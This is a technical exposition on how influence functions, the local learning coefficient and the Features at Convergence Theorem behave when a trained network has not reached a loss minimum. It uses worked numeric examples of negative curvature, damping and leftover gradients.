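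A model can keep learning beyond the budget of 20 tokens per parameter. OLMo-2 7B trained on 4 trillion tokens, or about 570 per parameter. Its schedule was set to reduce the step size to a tenth of its peak by 5 trillion tokens, but the developers ended this stage at 4 trillion, when the step size was about 19% of its peak. They then trained the model on another 50 billion tokens from a different data mix while reducing the step size linearly to zero.

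A step size that falls to zero stops the parameters from moving whether or not the gradient vanishes. If it falls linearly over the last 2,000 steps, for example, the step sizes in the final 100 steps add up to only about 2.5 times the peak step size. The loss curve then flattens because the parameters can hardly move, even if training at a larger step size would still lower the loss.

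## Methods that treat a trained network as a minimum

Several tools for studying trained networks rely on formulas that hold only at a minimum of the loss, or at least at a critical point. At other points, a program can usually still compute a number from the formula, but that number may not describe the network.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if it were retrained without a given training example. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s for small models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks, for instance to find the training images that contributed to a wrong prediction.

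Suppose the parameters θ* minimize the training loss L, and let ℓ_z be the loss on one example z. Reduce the weight of that example by a small amount ε, so that training minimizes L − εℓ_z. At the new minimizer θ(ε) the gradient is zero:

∇L(θ(ε)) − ε∇ℓ_z(θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives Hθ′(0) = ∇ℓ_z(θ*), where H is the Hessian of L at θ*. Therefore

θ′(0) = H⁻¹∇ℓ_z(θ*)

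Removing the example corresponds to ε = 1/n, so the predicted change in the parameters is H⁻¹∇ℓ_z/n. The predicted change in the loss on a test example is the dot product of this parameter change with the gradient of that loss.

The formula works well for simple models. If L is the average of (θ − yᵢ)²/2, the minimizer is the mean of the labels and H = 1. With 100 labels whose mean is 4, the formula predicts that removing a label of 9 lowers the mean by 0.05, and the actual drop is 0.0505.

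The derivation requires a zero gradient at θ* and an invertible Hessian H. The result describes a minimum only if H also has no negative eigenvalues. Suppose the curvature in some direction is −0.005 and ∇ℓ_z has a component of 1 there. The inverse curvature is −200, so the formula predicts that reducing the weight of z by ε moves the parameters by −200ε in that direction. But gradient descent on the reweighted loss, starting from θ*, would move them in the positive direction. The signs differ because the formula describes how a stationary point shifts, and this one is a maximum along that direction.

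Negative curvature also breaks the algorithms that compute the estimate. Koh and Liang compute the product of H⁻¹ and a vector v without forming H⁻¹. One of their methods scales the loss so that no eigenvalue exceeds 1 and then repeats x ← v + (I − H)x. In a direction with curvature −0.005, each repetition multiplies x by 1.005 before adding v. Over 5,000 repetitions, the number they used in one test, these multiplications compound to a factor of about 68 billion.

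### Damping

The usual fix is damping, which replaces H with H + δI for some δ > 0. With δ = 0.01, the curvature of −0.005 becomes +0.005 and its inverse becomes +200. The predicted move now has the right sign, but its size depends on the arbitrary choice of δ. The move would be 1,000ε with δ = 0.006 and about 11ε with δ = 0.1.

Damping also distorts comparisons between directions. With δ = 0.01, the damped inverse is about 67 for a curvature of 0.005 and 200 for a curvature of −0.005, so the downward-curving direction counts three times as much as the upward-curving one. In the language models where Cai and colleagues found rescaled eigenvalues near −850, damping on the same scale would have to exceed 850 to make those eigenvalues positive. Damping that large would suppress all but the sharpest upward directions.

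Koh and Liang tested damping on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps. The network had not converged, since another 500,000 steps on the full training set lowered the loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian was not positive definite, so they used damping of δ = 0.01. For the 100 most influential training examples, the predicted changes in the loss on a test image correlated at 0.86 with the changes they measured after retraining.

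This result is encouraging, but the test favoured the method. The retraining ran for 30,000 steps from the existing parameters, not from a new random start, and the test used the examples with the largest predicted effects, which are the easiest to distinguish from noise.

They also explain why a nonzero gradient g need not spoil the comparison between examples. Newton's method jumps to the critical point of the local quadratic approximation. With the weight of z reduced by ε, that jump is approximately

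−H⁻¹g + εH⁻¹∇ℓ_z

The first term is the same for every example, and the second is the influence estimate. But this approximation omits −εH⁻¹AH⁻¹g, which depends on the example through A, the Hessian of ℓ_z. In a direction where H has curvature 0.01 and both A and ∇ℓ_z have size 1, a gradient of 0.01 makes the omitted term as large as the influence estimate. The argument therefore requires the gradient to be small compared with the curvature, especially in nearly flat directions.

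### Changing the question

Basu and colleagues reported in 2020 that influence estimates for neural networks often fail to match retraining, and called them fragile. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources:

- Retraining usually begins from the original random start, whereas the formula describes a small change to the trained parameters.
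- Damping acts as a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters.
- If training had not converged, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The program only approximates the product with H⁻¹.

To measure each source, they retrained networks under a series of objectives that introduce these differences one at a time. They removed 20 randomly chosen examples individually. The table gives the average distance between the outputs of networks trained on successive objectives.

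| Model and data | Starting point | Damping | Unfinished training | Straight-line approximation | Approximate inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical data sets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fully connected network, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

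Unfinished training was the largest source for the transformer, which was trained for only ten epochs because it soon began to overfit. In a separate test on MNIST, this source shrank with longer training.

Bae and colleagues then define a quantity that influence functions do estimate well. They replace the training loss with a measure of how far the network's outputs have moved from their current values. For the squared loss, this means replacing every label with the network's own output. If θˢ denotes the parameters where training stopped, the new objective is

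(1/n) Σᵢ (G(θ, xᵢ) − G(θˢ, xᵢ))²/2 − εℓ_z(θ) + (δ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

At ε = 0 this objective is never negative and equals zero at θˢ, so θˢ is a global minimum no matter where training stopped. Its matrix of second derivatives at θˢ is the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, which omits the part of the Hessian that comes from the curvature of the network's output. The Gauss–Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the output.

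The two-parameter network shows how much this changes the problem. At u = v = 0.1, the loss (uv − 1)²/2 has curvature −0.97 along the line u = v, and the gradient is far from zero. The network outputs 0.01x at this point. If that output becomes the target, the loss becomes (uv − 0.01)²/2, the same point is a global minimum, and the curvature along the same line is +0.02.

Influence estimates match this new quantity much better than they match the results of retraining. For ResNet-20 on MNIST, the correlation between estimated and measured changes in test loss was 0.09 for retraining from scratch, 0.02 for retraining from the trained parameters and 0.81 for the new quantity. For AlexNet, an older image classifier, the corresponding correlations were −0.16, 0.51 and 0.99.

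The new quantity describes how the network would change if we raised its loss on a single example while keeping its other outputs nearly fixed. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. The quantity would not reveal that an example helped training leave a saddle, because the replacement objective has no saddle at that point.

### Influence over many training runs

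Two training runs on the same data usually produce different networks. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore try to predict how removing an example changes the distribution of trained networks. They think a poor match between predictions and retraining may partly reflect noise, because removing one example from a large data set shifts this distribution very little.

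One way to make the prediction is to differentiate through the training steps themselves. Let r be the derivative of the current parameters with respect to ε. For gradient descent on the full training set with step size η,

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH)rₜ + η∇ℓ_z

with H and ∇ℓ_z evaluated at the parameters of step t. If the parameters settle where all curvatures are positive and η is small enough, r converges to H⁻¹∇ℓ_z, the influence formula. In a direction with curvature −0.005, r grows without bound. With η = 0.1, a gradient component of 1 and r starting at zero, it reaches 200 after about 1,390 steps and 29,000 after 10,000. Damping of 0.01 therefore gives the right answer in this direction only for one particular length of training.

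Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of the convergence result for stochastic gradient descent with shrinking steps, without requiring a unique minimum or a convex loss. Like the theorems about wide networks, their result is conditional, because it covers only runs that approach local minima. The researchers expect r to diverge at a saddle. The theorem also requires that nearby gradient flows converge quickly and that ∇ℓ_z has no component along flat directions of the minimum, because such a component would make r grow by the same amount at every step along those directions. Even under these conditions, r can retain a component along the flat directions, and the influence formula misses it.

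In an experiment on predicting concrete strength, the correlation between the two kinds of estimate rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher for smaller steps. The missing component hardly affected the predictions.

The second derivation assumes that the final weights follow a probability density proportional to e^(−L/T), and lets T tend to zero. Influence functions then give the best small shift from the old distribution to the new one. This derivation does not apply to unfinished training, because the weights concentrate at the global minima in this limit.

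### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks around a local minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, propose it as a measure of a trained network's complexity. The definition starts with a local minimum w* of the population loss and a ball around it in which no point has a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss is less than L(w*) + ε. As ε tends to zero,

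V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

for some constant c and positive integer m. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ.

If the loss curves upward in all d directions, λ = d/2. Flatter minima have smaller coefficients. For x⁴/4, the width of the low-loss interval is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. For the two-parameter network, the low-loss region around a minimum is a strip along the curve uv = 1 with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2 rather than d/2 = 1.

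λ is undefined at a point with lower loss arbitrarily close by, because no ball meets the condition. Ignoring the condition at the saddle u = v = 0 would give an exponent of 0 regardless of how the loss behaves nearby. About half of any small disc around the saddle has a lower loss than the centre, so V(ε) approaches half the disc's area instead of zero as ε tends to zero.

Since nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network, Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling parameters near w*. With s = n/log n, they sample from a density proportional to

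exp(−s L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where L is now the training loss and the term with γ pulls the samples back towards w*. The estimate is

s · (average loss of the samples − L(w*))

In a direction with positive curvature h and no pull, the samples have variance 1/(sh) and average excess loss 1/(2s), so the direction adds 1/2 to the estimate regardless of h. This agrees with d/2 for d such directions.

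If training stopped above a nearby minimum, the samples drift towards that minimum. If the loss at w* is q above the loss at that minimum, the estimate is too low by about sq. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, s is about 4,620. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore lowers the estimate by about 46. If this reduction is larger than the coefficient at the nearby minimum, the estimate is negative, which is impossible for a volume exponent.

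Negative curvature has a similar effect. With the pull included, a direction of curvature h adds

sh / (2(sh + γ))

as long as sh + γ is positive. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues used γ = 1. A curvature of −0.005 then gives sh ≈ −23, which overwhelms the pull, and the samples move away until the loss curves upward again. With γ = 100 they would stay near w*, but the direction would add −0.15. An upward curvature of 0.005 would add only 0.09 instead of 0.5. A stronger pull therefore works much like damping, and reduces the estimate's dependence on the loss itself.

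Lau and colleagues warn that estimates of the coefficient can be negative when w* is not near a local minimum, or when the samples move into a region of lower loss. They suggest smaller sampling steps, shorter runs or a stronger pull toward w*, though each of these can make the samples less representative. When they tracked the coefficient during the training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they removed negative estimates and failed sampling runs by hand, and they report that these were too rare to change the curves. But positive estimates may also be too low, and removing the negative ones does not correct them.

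The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, where the true learning coefficient is known. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, obtained accurate estimates for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They took each measurement at the parameters that generated the labels, which are a global minimum by construction. Lau and colleagues also obtained accurate estimates at parameters reached by stochastic gradient descent. Neither test measures the error for a nonlinear network that stopped well short of a minimum.

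### The Features at Convergence Theorem

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for WᵀW, where W is the matrix by which a trained layer multiplies its input h(x). WᵀW describes the input directions that the layer amplifies.

Training minimizes the loss plus a weight decay penalty of κ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Let pᵢ be the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the layer's output Wh(xᵢ). By the chain rule, the gradient of the penalized loss with respect to W is

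M = κW + (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ h(xᵢ)ᵀ

Multiply both sides by Wᵀ from the left. The product Wᵀpᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the layer's input, written ∇ₕℓᵢ. Rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nκ)) Σᵢ ∇ₕℓᵢ h(xᵢ)ᵀ + WᵀM/κ

At a critical point M = 0 and the last term disappears, which gives the theorem. The derivation does not use the Hessian, so the formula holds at minima, maxima and saddles.

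Away from a critical point, the formula's error is exactly WᵀM/κ, which a small κ makes large. Suppose the layer has a single weight of 2, κ is 0.0001 and the remaining gradient M is 0.001. The true value of WᵀW is 4, but the error is 20, so the formula gives −16. The formula is accurate only when the remaining gradient is small compared with κW, which is 0.0002 in this example.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested the formula on five-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with κ = 0.0001. They trained each network until the loss on a batch fell to 0.001, and averaged the results over five runs. At that point the two sides of the formula were highly correlated in every layer, generally more so than those of two competing formulas.

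On CIFAR-10, however, the correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply to almost 1 only near the end. This would be expected if the gradient had been large compared with the weight decay term until then. A symmetrized version of the formula did somewhat better in the earlier period. High correlation is also a weaker test than equality, because it is unaffected by differences in overall scale.

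They also constructed a data set on which the best-known alternative, the Neural Feature Ansatz, fails. The Ansatz is a conjecture, based on experiments, that WᵀW is proportional to a power of a matrix built from the gradients of the network's output. After a million steps of Adam, the theorem's formula had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the true WᵀW, while the conjecture's formula had a similarity below 0.068.

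If one computes M and includes the error term, the equation holds for any weights, including random ones. The theorem is informative only because it predicts that the error term vanishes after training. A simpler check is whether the formula's result is symmetric, as WᵀW always is, because the gradient cannot be zero if the result is not symmetric.

The formula divides by κ, so it requires some weight decay. Many language models train with AdamW, which rescales the gradient of the loss but not the weight decay term. The rescaled gradient and the weight decay term can then cancel in the update without making M zero, so the formula may fail even if the run settles.

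### How gracefully the methods degrade

| Method | Effect of a remaining gradient | Effect of negative curvature | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Adds an error that depends on the example and grows in flat directions | Reverses the sign of the estimate in that direction | Damping, the Gauss–Newton matrix, a new target quantity |
| Local learning coefficient | Undefined; the estimate becomes too low | Undefined; the samples may drift away | Stronger pull, removal of negative estimates |
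| Features at Convergence Theorem | Adds WᵀM/κ | None | Further training, symmetrization |

In one respect, the Features at Convergence Theorem holds up best of these methods when the gradient is not zero, because its error shrinks in proportion to the gradient and we can measure it exactly. But the error is also divided by κ, so in practice the gradient must be very small. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the formula fitted well only near the end of training.

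Undamped influence functions fail abruptly because they invert the curvature: as a curvature falls from 0.001 to −0.001, its inverse jumps from 1,000 to −1,000. With damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix, the estimate changes smoothly and remains useful for a network that hasn't finished training, but only if the user wants the quantity Bae and colleagues defined rather than the result of retraining.

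The local learning coefficient has the least satisfactory correction. Its definition fails if points arbitrarily close to the trained parameters have even slightly lower loss. The estimate's error grows gradually with the possible improvement in loss, but correcting it requires the loss at the nearby minimum, which is unknown until training reaches it. Training briefly for longer gives a lower bound on the error. If the loss on CIFAR-10 falls by another 0.001 while the parameters stay within the sampled region, the original estimate was too low by at least about 5.
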